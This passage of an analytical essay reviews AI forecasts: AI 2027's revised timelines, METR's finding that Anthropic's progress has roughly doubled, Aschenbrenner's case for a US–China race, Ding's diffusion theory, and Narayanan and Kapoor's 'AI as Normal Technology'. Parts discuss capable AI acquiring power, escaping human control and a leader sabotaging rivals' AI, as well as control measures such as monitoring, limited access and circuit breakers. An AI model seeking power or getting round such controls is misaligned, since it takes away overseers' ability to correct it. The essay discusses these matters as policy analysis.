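and end after about 51, which means from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay this further, and gave mid-2028 to mid-2030 as their adjusted estimate in February.

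One result depended on an error in a graph the team had published for the scenario. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph, which showed a steeper curve.

AI's speed-up of AI research, the measure that mattered most to the scenario, was among the furthest behind. A critic pointed out that the team's own estimate put it at only 17% of the predicted level, and that computing power and test scores had pulled up the average. The team said they had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, so the real speed-up at the end of the year was close to what they had thought it was at the start.

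The AI 2027 team judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, including early AI agents that impressed people but made mistakes and struggled to attract ordinary users. The team was grading its own work, and it admitted that one long passage described things that were already true at publication. Nearly all of these predictions were about AI products and companies. The team had also said from the start that the forecast through the end of 2026 mostly extended existing trends, and that its uncertainty grew substantially after that. A good score for 2025 is therefore weak evidence that 2027 will go as described. Kokotajlo has called the second scenario more speculative than the first, because it involves predicting what happens after AI starts to accelerate its own development.

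### Later, then earlier, then much earlier

The team has revised its dates several times since publication and has also changed its milestones. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is harder to build. It is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone, with no human researchers, than have a team of the world's best researchers working without AI.

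| Date of revision | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lifland's dates move noticeably later |
| July 2025 | The median for a superhuman coder moves 1.5 years later |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full coding automation 3–5 years later than the old one |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates move slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | The whole team expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

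*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the December delay to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. An METR experiment earlier that year gave some support for this, finding that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's date forward by more than a year and Lifland's by a similar amount. By August the team had added methods based on revenue and on how much AI was speeding up programmers, and felt somewhat more confident.

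Three months later they changed their minds again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task would exist before 2028. The biggest reason for the change was a new report about one company.

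### What METR found at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at test results for unreleased models and records of staffing and computing power. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

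The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that the drop to 1.4 might be because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

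More computing power could not explain the acceleration, according to METR, which guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. Applying that share to the increase of 0.9 over the old pace gives

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

This matches what Lifland and colleagues estimated, that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. They calculated that this put the real world five months ahead of the scenario on a measure that had lagged far behind it in February.

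A 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress implies a much larger multiplier on research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from a round figure of 2. Part of overall progress comes from computing power, whose growth did not speed up, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, research speed grows with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine. Cotra raises this range to about ten because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff told the company that AI was multiplying their work by about twelve.

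Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to keep information from competitors. The removed material includes the reasons behind the 80% figure. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, and it took no payment from Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the findings extend to messier work. He still considers the main finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

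### Responsive forecasters or a weak model?

In August, even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, which used Kokotajlo's own settings, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November 2026 was less than 4%. Well-calibrated forecasters sometimes see 4% events, but this one concerned the model's central quantity and came less than three months after the forecast. Lifland and colleagues treated it as a failure of the model and began looking for the cause.

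Critics had doubted the models from the start. A blogger known as titotal objected that people should not base life decisions on models with no strong theoretical justification and no record of matching data. The team replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, and that intuition with a model is better. They compared their modelling to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare people without predicting the war precisely.

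That is a reasonable defence of building a model, but a weaker one of the model's dates, which can depend heavily on a single assumption. When one reader changed a setting in the December 2025 version so that AI's task length would grow exponentially with computing power, as it arguably had been doing, the forecast date for the automated coder became 2042. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged the problem, saying that nobody knew what task length would amount to full automation or whether any finite length would.

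Changing a forecast often is not in itself a fault. People who expect to shorten their dates next month should shorten them now, so a good forecaster's revisions are unpredictable and, over time, go in both directions. The team's revisions went in both directions, which counts in their favour.

The size of the changes matters too. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will reach a certain milestone by the end of 2027. If she is well calibrated, the squares of her later changes should on average add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 by the time the answer is known. Moving from 30% to 10% and then to 50% already adds up to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, with the question still open. A forecaster who keeps making changes that large is overreacting to each piece of news. This test is hard to apply to the AI Futures Project because the team has changed its milestones. But the team moved its dates back in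 December 2025, largely because it expected less help from AI in research, and moved them forward in November 2026 because AI was helping a great deal, so at least one of those changes was too big.

The surprise can also be a reason to doubt the measurement. If the true acceleration were 1.4, the figure METR got by including other companies, AI's share of it would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. That is at the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected for the year. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, and he thinks that anyone shocked by the report had not been paying enough attention. He also notes that someone looking only at public models could infer a single jump followed by the old rate of progress,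 but that results from unreleased models rule this out. On balance, the evidence favours a large acceleration, though its exact size is still uncertain.

Lifland and colleagues checked their new dates with several simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gave a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and extending the gains that Anthropic's staff reported gave mid-2028. These results support each other less than they seem to, because most rely on the same company's data. The team also looked at only the runs of its old model that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. But such runs were very unlikely under the old model, so that date depends on the model's most extreme settings.

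The team was right to take the report seriously, and forecasters who publish numbers that could turn out wrong are more useful than those who don't. But the model still looks weak. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model's range of outcomes was probably too narrow, and that is a reason to widen the new forecast as well as move it. The team used the new dates to argue that companies should urgently pause or slow frontier AI development. Anyone planning around these forecasts would do better to prepare for the full range of dates they have covered in the past year, from 2027 to the early 2030s, than to follow the latest median.

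### Society in 2026, as the scenario described it

The team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, which included little about society. The passages on 2026 include more that can be checked, although the predictions for "late 2026" can't be fully graded until the end of December.

| Scenario for 2026 | Reality by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices rise 30% | The Nasdaq Composite is up about 4% | Right direction, far too large |
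| AI takes some jobs and creates others | It has done both | Correct, but very hard to get wrong |
| The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil | Employment of young programmers had already fallen sharply by 2025 | Probably correct |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | The deadline is the end of December | Open |
| The leading AI company earns $35 billion | Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter alone | Too low |
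| The Defense Department quietly expands its direct contracts | It had signed large contracts by July 2025 | Right direction, later than reality |
| China begins to nationalise its AI research | Its AI companies remain separate and compete | Wrong |

The stock market forecast is specific enough to check. The Nasdaq, an American index with a large share of technology companies, ended 2025 at about 23,240 and stood at 24,187 on 4 December 2026, according to the news agency Xinhua. It was much higher in October, before AI shares fell, but even then it had risen by less than 20% for the year. The market did worse than the scenario forecast, even though AI companies' sales did better. Share prices also depend on interest rates, the cost of building data centres and how much growth investors already expected, so a correct forecast of strong AI sales is not enough to predict them.

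The scenario's most useful statement about jobs is that junior software engineers suffer because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches. Economists at Stanford found that by July 2025 the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. That supports the forecast, but much of the fall had happened before 2026, and economists disagree about how much of it AI caused. Companies had hired too many programmers during the pandemic, and higher interest rates then made them cut back. In the scenario, people who can manage teams of AI are also "making a killing", which is too vague to score without a figure for their pay.

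The protest is the easiest of the social predictions to check because it has a specific place, cause and crowd size. The prediction was bold, since demonstrations organised specifically against AI development through 2025 usually drew dozens of people and at most a few hundred.

The scenario's predictions about government have a mixed record. In the scenario, the Defense Department steps up its work with OpenBrain in late 2026, but bureaucracy slows the process. By July 2025 the real department had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In early 2026 it fell out publicly with Anthropic, which refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The team had expected procurement rules to cause friction, but the main dispute was over who decides how the military uses AI.

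The forecast about China was the clearest miss. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leadership commits to the race in mid-2026, merges the country's AI research into one collective and starts moving it to a secure zone beside a nuclear power station. The team reasoned that a government that saw AI's importance would want to take control of it. China's government treats AI as a national priority, but it has left the research to competing companies.

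AI 2027 does not mention the American congressional elections of November 2026 in its main text on that year. Its president first faces a major decision about AI in February 2027, after officials learn what Agent-2 can do. In this part of the story, politicians react to AI, and nothing they do for other reasons changes how fast it develops.

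## Situational Awareness and the race with China

*AI 2027* describes a race between the United States and China but does not recommend one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in June 2024 that the United States must win such a race. His *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, begins with trends in computing power and ends with a national strategy. According to Fortune (2025), it made him well known outside AI safety circles almost overnight. He now runs a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, which has about $1.5 billion and bets on AI, so he gains if investors come to share his view.

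### From a trend line to a government project

The argument runs through several essays:

1. The computing power used to train the best models grows about threefold a year, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of it each year. Together they multiply effective compute by ten. Companies also "unhobble" their models, for example by giving a chatbot tools.
2. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student. He expects another jump of that size by the end of 2027, which makes it "strikingly plausible" that AI will then do the work of an AI researcher.
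3. Hundreds of millions of such systems could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, according to *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. By about 2030 this would produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.
4. Superintelligence would develop new weapons so fast that a lead of a year or two would be decisive in war.
5. China can catch up by building more power stations and stealing American algorithms, so American laboratories need military-grade security.
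6. Private companies can't provide that security, and nobody should trust them with that much power. The US government will therefore take charge by 2027 or 2028, in what he calls The Project.

The first step uses Cotra's method but assumes much faster algorithmic progress, close to the rate that researchers later measured.

The last step is a prediction about politics. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner says he is mainly describing what will happen, and that the government will step in whether or not anyone thinks it should. He compares the situation to early 2020, when American officials dismissed COVID-19, but within weeks the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The Manhattan Project also started slowly. Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his early research, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941. Aschenbrenner allows the government project to take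 many forms, from outright nationalisation to a joint venture run through defence contracts, which makes the forecast more plausible but harder to score.

### How decisive could a lead be?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who favour racing typically avoid the term. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses the phrase "robust military superiority" instead. This is a much weaker condition, because a country can have the stronger army and still be unable to dictate terms to a rival with nuclear missiles.

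Aschenbrenner means something close to Bostrom's version. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he expects superintelligence to let a country destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can fire. Better sensors would find submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. His historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could create a similar gap.

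The Gulf War is weaker evidence than it looks. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that Iraqi units had prepared poor positions and often failed to post sentries, and that advanced weapons made those mistakes much more damaging. American marines with tanks from the 1960s also suffered very few losses. A more skilful army with Iraq's equipment would probably have done better.

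Disarming a nuclear power also requires near-perfect success. China has roughly 600 warheads, so destroying or intercepting 99% of them would leave six. Brodie had argued that the prospect of a few bombs getting through was enough to deter an attack. An American president would have to trust untested weapons to do better than 99%. Nobody can rule out that superintelligence would produce such weapons, but this step of the argument, unlike the first, relies on imagined inventions rather than measured trends.

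Aschenbrenner also wants a long lead for safety. With a two-year lead, he argues, the United States could pause for six months to make sure its AI was under control, but a two-month lead would leave no time to pause. He calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. When the superpowers cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained them little, but a country that secretly broke an AI treaty might win outright within months. He would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clearly losing.

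This argument assumes that a government could cheat without anyone noticing. Today's largest training runs need huge amounts of electricity and advanced chips from a few factories, both of which are hard to hide. But better algorithms could eventually make smaller data centres sufficient, and those would be easier to hide.

### Who graded the forecasts

Nathan Delisle published an audit in June 2025 that checked the essays' growth rates against public data. He found the overall pace "roughly supported". The largest training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 advanced chips, behind the trend of about 300,000, but total investment was keeping up.

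The next evaluation, *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026), appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Jamie Harris had Anthropic's Claude compare the main claims with evidence from web searches, and had Google's Gemini criticise the results twice. Harris supplied the prompts and worked on the presentation. The evaluation found that investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of the forecasts, test scores were broadly in line with them, and revenue and government action were behind.

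In June 2026 Edison (2026), who runs a website that tracks the forecasts, posted *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* on the same forum. Edison drew on both earlier evaluations and used AI for much of the research and drafting, so the scorecard isn't an independent check on them. The table gives Edison's verdicts and any later changes in the evidence.

| Forecast | Edison's grade, June 2026 | By December 2026 |
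|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work by 2025–26 | On track | Models have improved further |
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | On track | No reason to change the grade |
| AI investment heads towards $1 trillion a year | On track, and ahead of schedule | Already around $1 trillion worldwide |
| Open models fade and secret algorithms protect the American lead | Wrong | Chinese open models are still only months behind |
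| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open | More likely than it looked in June |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027–28 | Open | No such project, but more intervention |
| An intelligence explosion in 2027–29 | Too early | Too early |
| Superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early | Too early |

All three forecasts that Edison marked as on track concern AI's abilities or the resources going into it, but the strategy depends mostly on the other forecasts.

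### Why open models matter to the strategy

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Edison put two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, about three to six months behind the best American ones, at a fraction of the price.

Aschenbrenner's forecast was less absolute than the grade suggests. He expected developers to keep releasing open models, but only ones "a couple years" behind. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that algorithms would give American labs an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times as much computing power, or more, unless they leaked. He also expected the most important algorithms to leak to China within 12 to 24 months if security didn't improve. Strong Chinese models in 2026 are therefore consistent with part of what he wrote.

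Theft is only part of the explanation, because DeepSeek also made real architectural advances of its own. Chinese companies have apparently relied on distillation too, which means training a model on a better model's answers, although Harris reports that people still dispute how much this contributed. Guards and background checks at the laboratory don't prevent distillation, because a company can do it by posing as an ordinary customer.

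Aschenbrenner's own growth rate gives a sense of how far off he was. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an advantage of 10 to 100 times is a lead of one to two years. A lead of three to six months is worth only about

10^0.25 ≈ 1.8 to 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times.

A commenter objected to Edison's grade, arguing that investors are still putting a lot of money into companies with proprietary models and that the remaining gap is large enough to race over. Edison replied that if rivals can download a nearly equivalent model a few months later, secrecy only delays their access to the technology. Aschenbrenner would probably agree with the commenter, because he thinks a lead of months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion. But he also thinks a very short lead leaves no time for safety. By his reasoning, a lead of three to six months would still give the United States a reason to race,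 but much less opportunity to slow down once it was winning.

### What has happened since June 2026

Aschenbrenner underestimated AI spending. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he forecast worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion a year by 2027. Goldman Sachs puts the 2026 figure at 0.9% of world GDP, or roughly $1.1 trillion, and expects 1.3% in 2027. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* puts American spending alone above $1 trillion a year, but that total includes all software, computers and data centres, not just those for AI. Aschenbrenner was almost exactly right about the largest data centre. He expected it to use about a gigawatt in 2026, and in September Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts of power.

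*Situational Awareness* suggested that a big technology company might be earning AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year, so the forecast was too early, though perhaps not by much.

Situational Awareness was less accurate about what would hold China back. It argued that China could make good enough chips and would outbuild the United States because it could build power stations quickly. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The Chinese government has also delayed and discouraged imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, as a commenter on Harris's evaluation noted. That makes sense as a way to help Huawei,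 but it is an odd policy for a government racing to build AGI.

The grade on open models still stands because neither of Edison's conditions for returning it to "open" has been met. The first was that the gap would grow beyond about 18 months for two generations of models. The second was that someone would show that open models owed most of their performance to distillation and then find a lasting way to block it.

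The forecast that AI will do a researcher's work by 2027 looks more plausible than it did in June, when Edison wrote that nobody had shown AI doing research from start to finish on its own. Since then, METR has reported faster progress at Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project has brought its dates forward to 2027.

Governments have intervened more, but not in the way Aschenbrenner described. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, May 2026) found no merger of the laboratories, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies building AI together. The United States had also loosened its controls on chip exports. Then, in mid-2026, it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its two most capable models. According to *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026), Anthropic switched the models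 off for every customer within hours. *AI #179 Part 2* (Mowshowitz, August 2026) discussed a bill that would require the largest AI developers to hold licences.

These measures give the government more power over private laboratories but leave the companies in charge of building AI. The closest thing to a national project so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It gives scientists AI tools and government data but does not put the government in charge of developing superintelligence. A lenient scorer could still count a larger version of it as "some form of" government AGI project.

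### Ding on who gains from a new technology

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more power from spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than from inventing it first. Spreading it takes decades and depends less on a few brilliant inventors than on many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each industry.

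Ding tests the theory on three periods:

- During the first industrial revolution, France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools. Britain had more mechanics who could build and repair iron machinery, and it pulled ahead.
- In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry. The United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, helped by a broad system of engineering education.
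- In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake them because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. But American companies adopted computers more widely, and American universities trained many more software engineers.

These cases are good evidence that leadership in a glamorous industry isn't enough, but weaker evidence that diffusion decided the outcome. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of diffusion from other differences. For example, the United States also had a huge domestic market and abundant natural resources, and Japan suffered a financial crash in the early 1990s.

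Ding thinks people make a similar mistake about China today. In a 2023 article he separated measures of innovation from measures of diffusion in an international index. China ranked about 14th on average for innovation but about 47th for diffusion. He also counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, as a rough measure of how widely a country can train AI engineers. The United States had about 160 and China about 30. He compares China to the Soviet Union, whose scientific achievements led outsiders to overestimate an economy that was poor at putting new technology to use.

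Much of this evidence predates the current AI boom, and China adopts some technologies very quickly. It installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, and in 2025 its government set targets for getting AI into most of the economy by 2030. Cheap open models should help Chinese companies adopt AI too. If Ding is right, how widely China adopts AI could matter more to its power than whether its best model is six months behind.

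Ding's theory also applies to armies. He and Allan Dafoe, whose argument about military competition is more favourable to determinism, studied electricity's effects on war in *Engines of Power* (2023). They found that electricity took a long time to change how armies fought and that its benefits depended on a country's industrial base. On that view, a country with the first superintelligence would still need factories, trained forces and years of reorganisation to benefit from it.

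### Could AI break the pattern?

Unlike electric motors, AI might design better versions of itself and retrain the workers who use it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a small lead could grow rapidly once one side automates AI research, and that the leader could then interfere with its rival's AI projects. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software without needing more chips. If that is possible, a hardware shortage would not slow it.

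The same arithmetic that makes a six-month lead look small today makes it look enormous in an intelligence explosion. At ten times a year, the leader is about three times ahead. Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion to multiply algorithmic efficiency by 100,000 or more within a year. Six months at that rate is worth

10^2.5 ≈ 316 times.

The follower would still be only six months behind, but the leader would have much more capable AI during those six months.

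This reply to Ding depends on how fast AI improves after it automates research. Aschenbrenner accepts that the parts of research hardest to automate will slow progress, but by no more than a few years, according to *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*. METR found an acceleration of about twofold at Anthropic, far below the tenfold or more that he predicts after full automation. The leader would also have to turn its software into military power before its rival reached the same stage. Breaking into computer networks might take days, but building millions of drones requires factories, materials and physical tests, where Ding's bottlenecks are more likely to apply.

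So Ding's theory is a better guide to the economic competition over the next few years, when the benefits of AI still depend on companies and workers adapting to it. It would be a poor guide to a sudden intelligence explosion, because none of his cases involved a technology that could improve itself.

### Do race forecasts cause races?

Aschenbrenner presents The Project as a prediction, but some critics think the prediction changes what governments do. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his essays make the dangerous world they describe more likely. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that when twentieth-century governments treated threats to all humanity as matters of national security, they failed to deal with them.

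Races have started from mistaken forecasts before. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap", because intelligence reports suggested that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of the number deployed to between 10 and 25. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built up its own force. Aschenbrenner's favourite example is the atomic bomb, which scientists urged the United States to build because they feared Germany would get one first. Germany's programme, however, had stalled by 1942.

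For a forecast to cause a race in this way, policymakers have to believe it, act on it, and provoke a response. There is good evidence that people in Washington took the forecast seriously. In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Its report offered little evidence that China had such a programme. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a policy paper on how to run a project of this kind securely, credits Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto" with bringing the idea into the mainstream, and cites the commission's recommendation as a sign of growing support. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, also urges the "Free World" to win the AGI race. But similar language doesn't show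 that Aschenbrenner was the cause, since American officials were already worried about China and had imposed export controls on AI chips in 2022.

There is less evidence that the forecast has changed policy. Congress has not funded an AGI project. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan was titled *Winning the Race*, but it encouraged companies to release open models and promoted exports of American AI, while Aschenbrenner wanted secrecy. The government seems to have accepted the idea of a race with China more readily than his proposals for winning it.

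The response from China is weaker still. Commenters on Harris's evaluation disagreed about how competitive Chinese companies had become, but two of them saw little or no sign of a state-led push towards AGI. So far, that counts against Aschenbrenner's forecast of an all-out Chinese effort and against the claim that he has already helped to provoke one. The forecast could still do harm. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was close to a permanent advantage, they would have a strong reason to speed up their own work or sabotage American data centres, even if they were wrong.

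## AI as normal technology

Aschenbrenner and the AI 2027 team both start from what AI will be able to do and infer what governments and companies will then have to do. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the steps in between matter most. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, is the best-known pluralist account of AI's future. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to bring large changes. They think these changes will take decades and depend on many people's decisions.

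Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor meant "AI as Normal Technology" to describe the median outcome. Taken literally, that means they think events are as likely to move faster than the paper describes as they are to move slower.

### Four stages with separate speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from a new method to a changed economy into four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
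|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Shortages of computing power, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products, such as an AI code editor | Products must be reliable, and organisations don't write down much of what they know |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Users have to learn what a product is good for and change their habits |
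| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organisations, norms and laws change | Many people have to change at the same time |

Games and cars illustrate the second stage. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let companies drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But each round put people at risk, so companies could expand only gradually, and the process took more than two decades.

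Rushing AI into use is risky in medicine. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to alert doctors to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which could not help alert a doctor who had not yet noticed the condition.

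Narayanan and Kapoor had also compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. This is good evidence that adoption is slow where mistakes can do serious harm, but it is a poor guide to adoption in software or marketing, where a company can try a tool and drop it within days.

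For everyday work, *AI as Normal Technology* looks at how much people use AI as well as how many have tried it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes people 25% more productive during those hours, overall labour productivity rises by 0.125% to 0.875%. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that a survey of adults leaves out companies that connect their software directly to AI models, and probably misses the heaviest users.

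### Control as a choice

Many AI safety researchers fear that increasingly capable systems will acquire power and that people will then lose control of them. Most of these researchers try to prevent this by giving the systems safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from acquiring much power.

"AI as Normal Technology" takes its methods for controlling AI mostly from ordinary engineering. An operator can give a system access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, monitor it for unusual behaviour and install a circuit breaker that stops it automatically. The paper argues against having a person approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without looking, or a competitor without such checks would win the business. It predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising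 them.

Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will mostly choose control because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and that regulators can deal with companies that don't. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has had the best safety record and the more aggressive Cruise did worse. But the public can see a car crash and knows whom to blame. Where rivals quickly punish caution, control looks less like a free choice, as Dafoe argued about military competition. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI because it involves secret capabilities and different dynamics. That is reasonable for one essay, but it excludes the case in which technological determinism is most plausible.

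"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from events nobody predicted. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from phishing, so the paper recommends putting more effort into email filters and secure browsers than into restricting the model. It also favours early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, all of which would be useful even if the paper is wrong about AI.

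Criminals are a problem for the four-stage account, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in May 2026. An attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator before using AI to break into a network. Their relative calm about misuse therefore depends on a separate claim, that defenders can gain at least as much from AI as attackers do. They add that governments can't restrict AI as they restricted nuclear weapons, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. This is convincing for models that anyone can already download, but less so for training new ones, which still depends on a few chip factories.

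### Why they don't write scenarios

The AI 2027 team has often asked Narayanan and Kapoor what they think the world will look like in 2027. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they recall answering that it will look much like the world in 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they decline to give a scenario, arguing that political choices could produce very different futures. They also point out that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about life in an industrial country but could not have predicted electricity.

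The mixed record of forecasts about the internet gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's central thesis, that a long causal chain separates AI's capabilities from its effects. But the thesis is hard to test, and they call it "almost tautological" to many readers. A defender can explain slow adoption by the length of the chain and fast adoption by saying that people removed the bottlenecks, so neither outcome should count for much in the thesis's favor.

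The essay makes claims that events could contradict. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no deadlines or thresholds for them, so the right-hand column is only one reasonable reading.

| Claim | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events | Bots finish well ahead of strong human teams in several tournaments |
| AI will not outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests | AI does better than trained persuaders when agreeing has a real cost |
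| AI will spread slowly in high-stakes work | Hospitals let new models make diagnoses alone within a year or two |
| AI will transform the economy over decades | Growth stays far above past rates for several years before the mid-2030s |
| More human work will consist of controlling AI | Companies succeed after removing most human supervision |

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the EA Forum, includes a sharper test, apparently from Narayanan. He would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. AI agents can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day, but it would be hard to settle whether any of them is "fairly general".

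### Forecasting: close to a tie

The prediction about forecasting depends on the idea of irreducible error. Suppose the best possible analysis gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning. A forecaster who says 70% in every such case will average a Brier score of 0.21, and more computing power won't lower it. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained humans are already close to that limit on geopolitical questions. In chess, by contrast, a computer gains a decisive advantage from calculating faster.

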